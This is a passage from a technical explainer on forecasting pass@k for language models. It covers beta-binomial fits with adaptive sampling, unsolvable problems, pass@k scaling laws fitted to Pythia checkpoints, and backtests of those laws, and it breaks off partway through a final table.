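where B(x, y) = Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x + y) is the beta function. The evaluator multiplies these probabilities over all the problems and has a computer find the α and β that make the product largest. No grouping is needed, and a problem with no successes in ten attempts counts as evidence for a small p without being assigned a p of zero.

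The number of successes on each problem can distinguish benchmarks with the same pass@1. With ten attempts at each of 128 problems, about 35 problems should have no successes if success rates across problems follow Beta(0.5, 1), compared with about 21 if they follow Beta(1, 2).

With α and β in hand, the forecast for any k is

pass@k = 1 − [β/(α + β)] × [(β + 1)/(α + β + 1)] × … × [(β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)].

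Each bracket is the chance that the next attempt fails when all the earlier ones have failed. After i failures, the next attempt succeeds with probability α/(α + β + i). For Beta(0.5, 1), this probability falls from 33% on the first attempt to 4.3% after ten failures and 0.5% after a hundred, because each failure makes it more likely that the problem is hard.

### Where to spend the next attempt

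When k is large, easy problems need few attempts, but an evaluator doesn't know in advance which ones are easy. Kazdan and colleagues therefore make each new attempt on the problem with the fewest successes so far. They break ties by choosing the problem with the fewest attempts, and any remaining ties at random.

Until every problem has at least one success, this rule is the same as the method Meir and colleagues recommend for a fixed budget, which stops sampling each problem once it is solved. After that, the rule samples the problems again to get a second success on each.

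The order matters most when b is below 1, which Meir and colleagues describe as the common case for language models. The average number of attempts needed to solve a randomly chosen problem is then infinite. If a model works on each problem until it succeeds, the number it solves grows as the budget to the power b, so when b = 0.5, quadrupling the budget doubles the number solved. If the model instead moves on after each failure, and the supply of problems is large enough, the number solved is proportional to the budget. Meir and colleagues also use the results of such runs to estimate b.

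Uneven sampling of this kind biases simple estimates such as c/n, but it doesn't harm the beta-binomial fit. The rule selects each problem using only results already recorded, so the selection multiplies the likelihood by a factor that doesn't contain α or β, and the same α and β still maximize it. A problem solved on its third attempt gives the same evidence whether the evaluator had planned three attempts or stopped because of the success. This argument holds only if attempts are independent, so it doesn't apply to agents that learn from earlier failures.

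The rule helps most when a benchmark has a few very hard problems among many easy ones. One of the artificial tests, for example, had a single problem with p = 0.0001, while all the others had p between 0.1 and 0.3. The rule helps less when most problems are hard, because few of them drop out early and the attempts are spread almost evenly.

In another artificial test, half of 100 problems had p = 0.3 and the other half were impossible, so the true pass@1,000 was 50%. Equal sampling gave the impossible problems too few attempts to distinguish them from hard ones, so the forecast was too high. The adaptive rule kept sampling those problems as they failed, and its forecast approached 50% much faster as the budget grew.

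### The test against 10,000 attempts

Kazdan and colleagues tested the whole method on existing records with 10,000 attempts per problem, mainly from CodeContests, MATH and a set of safety tests, with three to six models on each. They gave each forecasting method a small part of the data and compared its forecasts, for k between 10 and 1,000, with the scores from the full records. In the main comparison, each method was given 10,000 attempts in total, as many as the full record has for a single problem.

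The beta-binomial fit with adaptive sampling came closest to the true scores across the models and benchmarks. For some models, its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods', so its typical error was less than a third as large. The grouped fit consistently underestimated scores at large k. The straight line did worst and often predicted pass rates above 100%, which the researchers capped at 100% before calculating the error.

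Those impossible predictions occur because the paper's regression makes pass@k itself a power of k, and a growing power eventually exceeds 100%. Brown and colleagues had used a power law for the negative log of the pass rate, which never predicts a pass rate above 100%. This weakens the comparison, because some of the straight line's poor performance may come from fitting the wrong quantity.

The comparison also changed two things at once, since the new fit used adaptive sampling while the older methods used equal sampling. Kazdan and colleagues say that they couldn't easily isolate the benefit of the sampling rule on the real benchmarks. Their appendix separates the two on artificial data, with p spread evenly between 0 and 1 on 64 problems, a total of 256 attempts and a forecast for k = 1,000. Taking square roots of the mean squared errors gives the typical miss in percentage points:

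| Method | Equal sampling | Adaptive sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped fit | 17.4 | 5.1 |
| Beta-binomial fit | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Here the choice of fit mattered far more than the sampling rule. For the beta-binomial fit, the uncertainty ranges of the two mean squared errors overlap, so the benefit of adaptive sampling isn't certain. The test also favors the beta-binomial fit, because success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1 exactly follow a beta distribution, Beta(1, 1). On a real benchmark, more data brings the fit closer to the best beta distribution, but that distribution may still give the wrong pass@k.

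Even 10,000 attempts can't measure a p much below 0.0001, so nobody has checked these forecasts for much larger k. Kazdan and colleagues note that AI companies may need forecasts for k several orders of magnitude higher. They add that fitting a power law may work better for those companies than it did here, because they can sample many more attempts.

### Problems that the model never solves

A beta distribution puts no problems at exactly p = 0, so every forecast based on one approaches 100% as k grows. That is wrong if the model can never solve some of the problems, or if a faulty answer key makes the verifier reject every correct answer to a problem.

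A few attempts per problem aren't enough to tell which case applies. Suppose the problems' success rates on benchmark X follow Beta(0.5, 1), while on benchmark Y, 10% of the problems are impossible and the success rates on the rest follow Beta(0.7, 1.19).

| k | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 5 | 63% | 63% |
| 10 | 73% | 73% |
| 100 | 91% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 89% |
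| No limit | 100% | 90% |

Up to k = 10, the two curves stay within about half a point of each other. With ten attempts at each of 128 problems, the counts of successes would look so similar that an evaluator could not reliably tell X from Y with any fitting method, so the forecasts for k = 1,000 would depend on which kind of distribution the evaluator assumed. A hundred attempts per problem would start to separate X from Y, because 9% of the problems on X and 14% on Y would still be unsolved.

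*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) allows for impossible problems by multiplying the beta forecast by a ceiling A. The formula comes from a model in which an AI system has memorised the answers but sometimes fails to retrieve them. A later version (Levi, 2025) defines A as the share of problems within the system's capacity. The system always fails on the rest. Levi fitted the formula to the MATH results of Gemma-2B, Llama-3-8B and Pythia-2.8B and found an exponent of about 0.35 and ceilings between 93% and 100%.

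A fitted ceiling of 93% doesn't prove that the other 7% of problems are impossible. If the model had a one-in-a-million chance of solving each of them per attempt, it would solve only about 1% of them with 10,000 attempts at each, and the curve would look almost the same as if they were impossible.

Levi's second account of the same curves shows how uncertain the ceiling is. It assumes that every problem the model can solve has the same p and that attempts become less independent as they accumulate, so the i-th attempt counts as only i^(−κ) of an independent one. In one fit, κ is 0.62, and 10,000 attempts count as about 85 independent ones. This account also fits the data well at large k, but it puts the three models' ceilings at 80%, 92% and 95%.

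Differences in p are the better explanation, because Brown and colleagues drew their attempts independently. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with more attempts, as independence predicts. Levi offers the second account only as an effective description. Still, two formulas that fit the observed range about equally well predict maximum scores for a model that differ by as much as 13 points.

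Kazdan and colleagues also tried a version of their fit with a separate group of problems that the model never solves (p = 0). This version doesn't assume that the model eventually solves every problem, but it has to estimate the size of that group as well as α and β. The example of X and Y shows that a small sample isn't enough to do this. If the forecast matters, an evaluator can run both versions and report the range between them. Checking the unsolved problems for faulty answer keys may help more.

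### A finite benchmark has a last problem

The theorem assumes infinitely many problems, always including some with even smaller p, but a real benchmark has a hardest problem. Once the model has almost certainly solved all the others, the average failure rate is the hardest problem's failure rate divided by the number of problems. From then on, the average falls exponentially with more attempts, or stays flat if the hardest problem is impossible.

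This point comes roughly when the power law predicts less than one unsolved problem. On a benchmark of 128 problems, that happens at about k = 256 for Beta(1, 2) and about k = 13,000 for Beta(0.5, 1). Beyond it, the smooth curve still describes similar problems in general, but the score on these particular 128 depends on the p of one or two of them. The error in pass@k is small, because one problem is worth only 0.8 points. But a forecast that the unsolved share will fall from 0.5% to 0.1% is meaningless on a benchmark this small.

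### Training changes the exponent

All of these methods describe one finished model. In *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, Levi (2026) studies how the exponent changes during training, using a linear model simple enough to solve mathematically. The model is trained on N examples with noisy target values, and the noise is much larger for some inputs than for others. An attempt succeeds if a fresh draw of the noisy value falls close enough to the model's prediction.

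This reverses the usual setup, in which the model's answers vary and the correct answer is fixed. Levi argues that when the tolerance is small, the difference changes the law's constants but not its exponent.

For large k, the failure rate in this system is the sum of two power laws,

failure rate ≈ P × k^(−b) + P_N × k^(−g).

The exponent b depends only on how many inputs are extremely noisy, and training does not change it. The exponent g is inversely proportional to the model's average squared error. The smaller exponent dominates at large k, so an evaluator would observe that one.

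Suppose b is 0.4 and g starts at 0.2. The model is undertrained, so many ordinary inputs look hard, and the observed exponent is 0.2. Halving the squared error raises g to about 0.4, which makes the curve steeper. Further training can still lower the failure rate at each k, but it no longer changes the observed exponent, because b now limits it. Levi concludes that a developer with a fixed budget should favour training until the exponent stops rising, and extra attempts after that.

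Two experiments showed this pattern, with the observed exponent rising with the amount of training data and then levelling off. In the first, Levi trained a linear classifier on images whose labels people disagree about, and used the disagreement as the noise. In the second, a small language model, Flan-T5-small, learned from a larger model's solutions to between 10 and 6,309 GSM8K problems.

The 2024 model derives the pass@k curve from a given spread of p, while the 2026 model explains part of where that spread comes from. The 2026 model's weakest assumption, when applied to large language models, is that the task fixes the limit b. Levi acknowledges that a stronger model may in effect make a reasoning task simpler and so raise the limit. The mathematics covers single numerical predictions from a linear model, which are very different from written solutions, and the language-model experiment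 used one small student model.

The Pythia results loosely fit the idea. The exponents Schaeffer and colleagues fitted on MATH rise from 0.19 for the 70-million-parameter model to 0.32 at 1 billion and 0.37 at 12 billion, with no clear sign of levelling off. However, these models differ in size, while Levi's theory concerns the amount of training data.

Because the exponent changes with model size, borrowing one from another model can make a forecast inaccurate. The fitted curve for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia rises from a pass@1 of 1.6% to 87% at k = 10,000. With the same starting point but the smallest model's exponent, the forecast at k = 10,000 would be 50%.

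## Fitting scaling laws to pass@k across models of different size

A developer deciding whether to train a larger model can't sample from it yet, so it helps to forecast how pass@k, at a fixed k, grows with training compute. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer et al., ICLR 2026) fitted three formulas for this growth to results from a family of small models, with k from 1 to 10,000. At k = 1, the fit suggested a limit to how much extra compute could improve the score. At high k on one of the two benchmarks, the limit disappeared, and each increase in compute helped more.

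### The models and their attempts

Schaeffer and colleagues used Pythia, a 2023 family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers trained the models on up to 300 billion tokens and saved copies, called checkpoints, during training. Schaeffer and colleagues used eight checkpoints of each size, leaving out some that had behaved abnormally after very long training. They estimated each checkpoint's training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. The estimates span about five orders of magnitude, up to 2.16 × 10^22 operations.

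The researchers knew of no other public family with so many sizes and checkpoints and a known token count for each. However, a checkpoint from the middle of a long run may score differently from a model whose developers planned to stop there, because developers usually adjust the training settings towards the end of a run.

Every checkpoint attempted the same 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, at temperature 1. It made at least 16,384 attempts at each problem, then continued until it had ten successes or reached 32,768 attempts. The unbiased formula can therefore estimate pass@k for every k up to 10,000. Stopping at the tenth success overstates p on the hardest problems, by about 10% at most.

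Sampling on this scale is expensive, though probably less so than the paper suggests. It estimates that the GSM8K attempts took more than 81,000 hours on A100 processors, or $112,000. That calculation uses 320,000 attempts per problem, but the sentence introducing it gives 32,000, which would reduce the estimate to about 8,100 hours and $11,000. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because the reported total of about 500 million GSM8K attempts is more than the stated limits allow.

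### Three formulas

The first formula has the form that OpenAI used for GPT-4, with an added constant:

−log(pass@k) = E0(k) + C0(k) × C^(−α(k)).

Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the formula separately for each k, so all three parameters can change with k. The exponent α sets how fast the second term shrinks as compute C grows. Ten times the compute multiplies that term by 10^(−α). C0 sets the term's size. E0 is the irreducible error, which remains however large C becomes.

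Two checkpoints can use the same compute very differently. A model with 1 billion parameters has used 1.8 × 10^21 operations after 300 billion tokens, and so has one with 12 billion parameters after 25 billion tokens. The compute law has to predict the same score for both. The second formula separates the number of parameters, N, from the number of training tokens, D:

−log(pass@k) = E0′(k) + N0(k) × N^(−β(k)) + D0(k) × D^(−γ(k)).

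On GSM8K, this law fit the checkpoints more closely than the compute law at every k, partly because it has five adjustable numbers instead of three. It was comparatively inaccurate for the checkpoint with the most compute, which is closest to the models a developer would want to forecast.

The third formula uses the gold references, the worked solutions supplied with the problems. GoldProb is the probability that a model assigns to a problem's gold reference, averaged over the benchmark:

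−log(pass@k) = ξ0(k) + K0(k) × [−log(GoldProb)]^κ(k).

Here ξ0 is again a constant and κ an exponent. This law also fitted the GSM8K results more closely than the compute law did. Computing GoldProb takes one pass over each solution instead of thousands of attempts, but it requires a trained model, so a developer who wanted to forecast the results of a model that doesn't exist yet would first have to forecast its GoldProb.

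The paper describes GoldProb as an average log-likelihood, but its formula averages the probabilities and then takes the logarithm. If a model gives two solutions probabilities of 10^(−20) and 10^(−60), averaging the probabilities gives about 5 × 10^(−21), while averaging the logarithms corresponds to a probability of 10^(−40). GoldProb as the formula defines it therefore depends almost entirely on the solutions with the highest probabilities.

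It isn't obvious why this law works, since a problem can have a huge number of valid solutions and the gold reference is only one of them. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open why the gold reference's probability tracks the pass rate so well, and whether it would still do so if developers trained models to raise that probability.

### What happens as k rises

On GSM8K, the compute law's E0 falls from about 2 at k = 1 to roughly zero by k = 100. Its exponent α rises from 0.121 at k = 1 to 0.375 at k = 10,000. Another figure caption in the paper gives a rise from about 0.15 to about 0.3, so these exponents are approximate. On MATH, E0 is still about 0.45 at k = 10,000, and α reaches about 0.58.

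| | GSM8K, k = 1 | GSM8K, k = 10,000 | MATH, k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | about 2 | about 0 | about 0.45 |
| α | 0.121 | 0.375 | about 0.58 |
| Second term after 10 times the compute | 76% of its old value | 42% | 26% |
| Compute needed to halve the second term | 300 times as much | 6.3 times | 3.3 times |

Suppose a model has a pass@1 of 2% on GSM8K. Under the law for k = 1, ten times the compute would raise that to 3.2%. If another model has a pass@10,000 of 60%, the law for k = 10,000 predicts that the same increase in compute would raise it to 81%.

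The other two laws change in the same direction. The constant in the parameters-and-tokens law starts at 3.87 on GSM8K and reaches zero by about k = 300. In the gold-reference law, the constant also falls towards zero and the exponent κ rises.

C0 rises about ten-thousandfold between k = 1 and k = 10,000, but this is mostly a side effect of the larger α. C0 is the value of the second term for a model trained with a single operation, which is far outside the data. At 10^20 operations, raising α from 0.121 to 0.375 makes C^(−α) about 120,000 times smaller, so C0 must be much larger to keep the curve near the measured scores.

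### Why extra attempts make the curve steeper

Schaeffer and colleagues connect the fall in E0 to the exponential fall in each problem's failure rate, but they don't derive how α should change. A short calculation that isn't in their paper explains the direction of both changes.

When k × p is small, pass@k is about k × p. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, derive bounds that show how good this approximation is. For one problem, pass@k is at most k × p and at least k × p × e^(−kp), so the two differ by less than 10% while k × p is below 0.1. If this holds for all the problems that matter to the score, the benchmark's pass@k is about k times its pass@1, and

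−log(pass@k) ≈ −log(pass@1) − log k.

Raising k therefore subtracts the same amount, log k, from every model's negative log pass rate. Suppose a small model has a pass@1 of 0.1%, and a model with a thousand times the compute has 1%. Their negative log pass rates are 6.9 and 4.6, a ratio of 1.5. Ten attempts subtract about 2.3 from each, leaving 4.6 and 2.3. The difference between them is unchanged, but the ratio is now 2. The exponent of a pure power law depends on the ratio, so it rises from 0.06 to 0.10.

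If the law includes a constant, E0, the subtraction first lowers it. An E0 of 2 would reach zero at k = e^2, or about 7, with C0 and α unchanged. E0 can't go below zero in this law, so at larger k, α has to rise for the curve to keep fitting the scores.

In the actual fits, E0 reached zero only at about k = 100. Differences between problems slow this decline because further attempts at problems that a model has already solved add nothing, so the average gains less than log k. The next table shows the effect for the same two models. In one case every problem has the same p, and in the other p follows a beta distribution with many values near zero (its first parameter is 0.3 for both models). Each exponent comes from a power law without a constant that passes through the two models' scores.

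| k | Small model, equal p | Large model, equal p | Exponent, equal p | Exponent, varied p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 63% | nearly 100% | 1.34 | 0.13 |

When p varies, the exponent stops rising at about 0.13, whereas the Pythia exponents kept rising up to k = 10,000, probably because the example gives both models the same pattern of very hard problems. In the earlier MATH fits, the exponent b, which sets how fast −log(pass@k) falls with k, was 0.18 higher for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model than for the 70-million-parameter one. The larger model's −log(pass@k) therefore falls faster, and the ratio between the two models' values keeps growing with k. If both models trained on the same number of tokens, that difference in b would add about 0.3 to the compute exponent between k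 = 1 and k = 10,000, compared with the reported rise of 0.25 on GSM8K.

### The same pattern in other models

Krajewski and colleagues, who work at Apple, found a similar interaction between compute and attempts in their own models, which had up to 17 billion parameters. On HumanEval, the negative log pass rate fell roughly as a power of k, and it fell faster for models with more training compute. They described this with

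log(−log(pass@k)) = log A + a × log C + b × log k + d × log C × log k,

where A, a, b and d are fitted constants. The last term makes the exponent for k depend on compute. It also makes the exponent for compute change in proportion to log k, so if more compute steepens the curve in k, a larger k must steepen the curve in compute. The formula has no irreducible error, so the steepening can't come from a trade-off between α and E0. The researchers present the law as a description of their data, without a full explanation of why it holds.

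A third group gives k a separate term. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, add it to the usual terms for parameters and tokens:

average of −log(pass@k) = E + A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−β) + G × k^(−γ).

In this law, a larger k lowers the constant part and leaves the effect of N and D unchanged. That matches the small-p calculation, in which every model's negative log pass rate falls by the same amount. The drop can't stay equal across models once some pass rates are close to 100%, because a negative log pass rate of 0.1 can't fall by 2.3, the amount the calculation gives for a tenfold increase in k.

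The two groups also fit different quantities. Roberts and colleagues take the logarithm of each question's pass rate and then average, while Schaeffer and colleagues average the pass rates and then take the logarithm. Averaging logarithms gives far more weight to questions with a tiny p. For those questions, pass@k stays close to k × p up to larger values of k, so a separate term for k is more reasonable when fitting the averaged logarithms than when fitting the benchmark's ordinary pass@k.

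### Is the irreducible error a real limit?

Taken literally, E0 = 2 means that no amount of compute could raise pass@1 on GSM8K above e^(−2), or 13.5%. This would have to be a limit on reliability, with even an infinitely large model succeeding on only 13.5% of its single attempts. If 86.5% of the problems were impossible instead, they would stay unsolved at any k, and E0 would still be 2 at k = 100, but the study found it was about zero.

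Other models have passed that limit with similar amounts of compute. Krajewski and colleagues tested their forecasts on models that are small by 2026 standards, trained with roughly 6 × 10^21 to 4 × 10^22 operations. This range includes the largest Pythia model. For GSM8K they report an average error of 5.59 percentage points, or 9.67% in relative terms. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a weighted average of the models' actual scores, about 58%.

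Training data probably accounts for much of the gap. A quarter of the training data for the Apple models was code and worked mathematics. When the researchers trained models on C4, a collection of ordinary web pages, using up to 6 × 10^21 operations, the models did no better than chance on mathematics and code. A scaling law fitted to those models would have predicted almost no improvement on GSM8K from more compute.

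The data also constrain E0 only weakly. With α = 0.121, increasing compute by five orders of magnitude shrinks the second term only to a quarter of its starting value. The data therefore end well before the curve levels off, and the estimate of E0 depends on assuming that the same power law holds beyond them.

The constant for MATH fails the same test. An E0 of 0.45 at k = 10,000 implies a ceiling of 64%, but the earlier curve for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, fitted to Brown and colleagues' samples, reached 87%. The problems and sampling settings may differ between the studies, but a model from the same family can apparently exceed that ceiling.

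A benchmark can have a real limit on its scores, for example because its answer key contains mistakes. Brown and colleagues found one wrong answer among 128 GSM8K problems. If that mistake made the problem impossible, the irreducible error would be about 0.008 at every k. Krajewski and colleagues leave the constant out of their main law because a perfect score should be possible in principle, but they offer a version with a ceiling for benchmarks that contain mistakes. For Pythia, E0 is better read as a number that helps the curve fit these models over this range of compute than as a real limit.

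### Comparing GSM8K with MATH

Schaeffer and colleagues interpret MATH's larger E0 as a measure of its difficulty. They also conclude that harder benchmarks have steeper power laws at high k, because GSM8K scores are close to 100% and leave less room for improvement.

MATH is certainly harder for these models, but the exponents 0.58 and 0.375 aren't directly comparable. The MATH exponent describes only the part of the curve above 0.45, while on GSM8K the constant is zero and the exponent describes the whole curve. To compare them, one can calculate how steeply the full negative log pass rate falls on logarithmic axes. For a law with a constant, that slope is

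α × (y − E0) / y, where y = −log(pass@k).

On MATH at k = 10,000, the slope is close to 0.58 only when the pass rate is very low. It drops to 0.375, the GSM8K value, when pass@10,000 reaches about 28%, and to 0.29 at 41%. Above 28%, the same percentage increase in compute therefore reduces the negative log pass rate by a smaller proportion on MATH than on GSM8K. A fit to MATH without the constant would probably have given a lower exponent.

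Approaching a 100% pass rate doesn't necessarily flatten the curve either, because going from 90% to 99% divides the negative log pass rate by about ten, just as going from 35% to 90% does. With only two benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether the exponent depends on difficulty itself, on how p varies across the problems, or on how well the training data match them.

### How the compute law follows from parameters and tokens

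Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the compute law is the best case of the parameters-and-tokens law. It gives the score a developer would get by dividing each compute budget optimally between model size and training data.

With k and C fixed, a larger model leaves compute for fewer tokens. Increasing N therefore lowers the term N0 × N^(−β) and raises the term D0 × D^(−γ). Their sum is smallest when a slight increase in N lowers the first term by exactly as much as it raises the second:

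β × N0 × N^(−β) = γ × D0 × D^(−γ).

Combining this with C = 6ND gives the best model size, which is proportional to C^(γ/(β+γ)). Putting that size into the first term makes it proportional to C^(−βγ/(β+γ)). The second term is a fixed multiple of the first, so the sum follows the same power law. Its exponent is

α = βγ/(β + γ) = (1/β + 1/γ)^(−1).

If β and γ are both 0.3, for example, α is 0.15, and the best N and D both grow as the square root of compute. If a developer instead keeps the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, the exponent is half the smaller of β and γ. This equals α when β and γ are equal, but with β = 0.4 and γ = 0.2, the exponent falls from 0.133 to 0.1.

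The constant doesn't depend on how the developer divides the compute, so the two laws should have the same one. But the GSM8K fits at k = 1 give constants of about 2 and 3.87, which imply ceilings of 13.5% and 2.1%. The theorem is still correct, but it describes models trained with the best division of compute, and the researchers fitted the compute law to all the checkpoints. Many were far from the best division, since the smaller models trained on far more text for their size than the larger ones did. The disagreement is another reason not to treat either constant as a limit.

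The same mathematics gives the cost of a poor division. Let r be the model's size divided by the best size for its compute budget. The part of the negative log pass rate above the constant is then larger than it needs to be by the factor

Φ(r) = [γ × r^(−β) + β × r^γ] / (β + γ),

and the model performs as if its developer had spent only Φ^(−1/α) of the compute. With β = γ = 0.3, the results are:

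| Model size compared with the best | Training tokens compared with the best | Share of compute used effectively |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 2 times | 87% |
| A tenth | 10 times | 23% |
| A hundredth | 100 times | 0.7% |

Small departures from the best size cost little, but large ones waste most of the budget.

### Counting the cost of the attempts

This penalty doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model. A smaller model needs less compute per attempt, so the same amount allows more attempts. Roberts and colleagues include this compute in their law. Generating a token takes about 2N operations, so k attempts take about 2Nk operations per token.

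Under a fixed budget, a larger model gets fewer attempts, so the term G × k^(−γ) grows with model size. This makes the best model smaller, and the developer can use the saved training compute to train on more tokens. If k were fixed instead, the same N and D would be best under this law for every k.

Roberts and colleagues' second method predicts pass@k directly. It assumes that p follows a beta distribution across questions, and that the average and spread of p depend on the model's loss, so a larger k can help some models more than others. They fitted both methods to 106 checkpoints with between 5 million and 901 million parameters and extrapolated to 10^25 training operations. With both methods, the predicted best model is much smaller, and trained on far more text, than the usual rule of about 20 tokens per parameter would give. The difference is larger with the second method.

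To test the recommendation, they trained small models for longer than the usual rule advises. With the same inference budgets, these models did better than models that followed the rule, and the advantage remained after fine-tuning (further training on examples of the desired behavior). All of the tested models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the eight tasks were simple. Four of the tasks consisted of short questions written by other AI models. The recommendation also depends on a verifier that can recognize a correct attempt.

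## Testing which k gives reliable forecasts

A formula can fit the scores of existing models well and still forecast a larger model's score badly. A developer can check for this by backtesting before paying to train the larger model. The developer fits the formula only to smaller models, uses it to predict the score of a larger model that already exists, and compares the prediction with the measured score.

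Schaeffer and colleagues backtested all three of their pass@k laws for the Pythia models. By their measure of error, the compute law's forecasts of pass@10,000 on GSM8K were worse than its forecasts of pass@1 or pass@100. Some of that difference probably comes from the measure, which turns small misses into large errors when scores are close to 100%.

### How the backtest works

The target was the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model after 300 billion tokens of training. It was the most expensive checkpoint in the study, at 2.16 × 10^22 operations. For each value of k, the test of the compute law has five steps:

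1. Choose a compute cap below the target's compute.
2. Fit the law to all the checkpoints under the cap, which gives values for E0, C0 and α.
3. Put the target's compute into the fitted law to predict its −log(pass@k).
4. Calculate the relative error, |predicted − measured| / measured, where both values are −log(pass@k).
5. Raise the cap and repeat.

If the fit is limited to models trained with at most a hundredth of the target's compute, it can use a 1-billion-parameter model trained on up to 36 billion tokens, as well as the 12-billion-parameter model itself trained on up to 3 billion tokens. The fit can therefore include early checkpoints from the target's own training run, which may make the test easier than forecasting a model whose training hasn't started.

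At k = 1 and k = 100, the compute law's relative error on GSM8K levelled off at about 0.1 once the fit included checkpoints with at least about 1/100 of the target's compute. At k = 10,000, it levelled off only once the fit included checkpoints with at least about 1/30 of the target's compute, and the paper reports only that the final error was below 1. That bound is loose, because a relative error of 1 means the predicted value was either zero or twice the measured one. When the fit included only checkpoints with less compute than these thresholds, the errors were larger and the fitted parameters were unreliable.

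### What a relative error means in points

The same relative error in −log(pass@k) can produce a large or small error in the forecast score, depending on the true score. If the true score is P and the relative error is ε, the forecast is either P^(1+ε) or P^(1−ε). The table applies these formulas to four hypothetical scores.

| True score | Forecast with a 10% error | Forecast with a 100% error |
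|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.1% or 4.3% | 0.09% or 100% |
| 37% | 33.5% or 40.9% | 13.7% or 100% |
| 90% | 89.1% or 91.0% | 81% or 100% |
| 98% | 97.8% or 98.2% | 96% or 100% |

When relative error is calculated on the negative logarithm of the score, a forecast of 96% for a model that scores 98% has ten times the error of a forecast of 2.1% for a model that scores 3%. Few people would call the 96% forecast ten times worse. It is two points too low, though it implies twice as many unsolved problems. The 2.1% forecast is less than a point too low but underestimates the number of successes by 30%.

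By this measure, the relative error of a forecast that is one percentage point too low also depends heavily on the true score. The error is 51% if the true score is 98%, 3% if it is 50%, and 12% if it is 3%.

On GSM8K, the paper's rounded parameters imply that the Pythia target has a pass@10,000 between 96% and nearly 100%, and a pass@1 of about 2%. With 128 problems, solving one fewer lowers a score of 98% by less than a point but raises its negative log by about 40%. A difference of two or three problems could therefore produce a relative error just below 1.

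Krajewski and colleagues reported both absolute and relative error for their forecasts of larger Apple models, and which benchmark looks more predictable depends on which measure is used. On LBPP, a set of programming problems, their power law missed by 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 3.0 points on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of sentence completion. But as a share of the true score, the error was 13.4% on LBPP and only 3.7% on HellaSwag, because the models scored around 11% on LBPP and 80% on HellaSwag.

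The right measure depends on the decision:

- **Deciding if a training run is worth its price.** The developer wants to know how many problems the model will solve, so the error in percentage points is the natural choice.
- **Assessing a rare but dangerous ability.** Pass rates of 0.1% and 1% differ by less than a point, but one means ten times as many successes as the other. The ratio of the forecast pass rate to the true one shows this.
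- **Planning for failures.** If people have to handle every problem that the model can't solve, going from 98% to 96% doubles their work. Near 100%, the negative log pass rate is almost equal to the failure rate, so its relative error is a good measure here.
- **Choosing between two training datasets.** Only the ranking matters, and a forecast can be wrong about both scores and still pick the better dataset.

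Comparing errors across k also requires accounting for how much the scores change. One way is to compare the law's error with that of a naive forecast that the target will score no better than a model at the compute cap. On the study's fitted curves, the naive forecast has a relative error of about 37% at k = 1 with a cap at 1/100 of the target's compute, and between 200% and 260% at k = 10,000 with a cap at 1/30.

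The compute law's error at k = 1 was about 10%, roughly 70% lower than the naive error. At k = 10,000 its error was below 100%, at most half the naive error. These figures are based on rounded parameters, but they suggest that the forecasts at the two values of k differed less in quality than the raw errors imply.

### Stable parameters and accurate forecasts

The three laws forecast the target about equally well. The parameters-and-tokens law became reliable at every k once the fit included checkpoints within a factor of about 100 to 300 of the target. Its errors were slightly lower than the compute law's at small k, but not at large k. The gold-reference law was also slightly better than the compute law at small k, but slightly worse at large k.

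More adjustable numbers didn't reliably help in the Apple tests either. Krajewski and colleagues compared their power law, which has two adjustable numbers, with a formula that has six and allows the curve to bend. Each was more accurate on six of the twelve benchmarks. The power law had the lower average error, 2.0 points against 2.5, in forecasts for models with up to 6.7 times the compute of those in the fit.

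The Pythia laws differed much more in how early their parameters settled, meaning how little compute the models in the fit could use before the fitted values moved away from those of the full fit. On GSM8K, the gold-reference law's parameters settled using models with about 100,000 times less compute than the target. The other two laws needed models with only about 30 to 300 times less compute than the target.

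Schaeffer and colleagues suggest in an online summary of the paper that this makes gold references a robust signal for long-range forecasting. But the backtest showed no overall gain in accuracy. A real forecast would also require predicting the target's GoldProb (the average probability it gives to the reference solutions), and any error in that prediction would carry over to the pass@k forecast.

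The stability also didn't carry over fully to MATH:

| Parameter | What it describes | How far below the target it was stable on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| α | effect of compute | 1,000-fold |
| β | effect of model size | 1,000-fold |
| γ | effect of training tokens | 10-fold |
| κ | effect of gold-reference probability | 100-fold |

On MATH, the gold-reference exponent κ was less stable than the compute exponent α. Schaeffer and colleagues don't know whether the cause is the problems' difficulty, their match to the training data, or something else.

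Unstable parameters can still give similar forecasts, because a change in one parameter can compensate for a change in another. Suppose a model family's −log(pass@1) is 8.0 at 10^18 operations and 5.5 at 10^20. A law with a constant of 2 and an exponent of 0.117 passes through both points, as does a law with no constant and an exponent of 0.081.

| Training compute | Forecast with a constant of 2 | Forecast with no constant |
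|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| 10^26 | 6.8% | 17% |

The two laws have very different parameters, but at 10^22 operations their negative log pass rates differ by only about 6%. At 10^26, the score forecast from one is more than twice the score forecast from the other. Stable parameters matter most for long extrapolations like this one, or for interpreting the constant as a real limit.

Stable forecasts can still be wrong. If scores begin to depart from the formula only near the target, fits to models trained with less compute can produce similar forecasts that are all inaccurate.

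### Is there a best range of k?

Small models all score close to zero with one attempt per problem, and large models all score close to 100% with 10,000 attempts. A moderate k might leave more useful differences between the models, and so give better forecasts.

The table shows this for four invented models. For each, p follows a beta distribution whose first parameter is 0.5, which puts p near zero for many problems.

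| Average p | k = 1 | k = 100 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1.0% | 42% |
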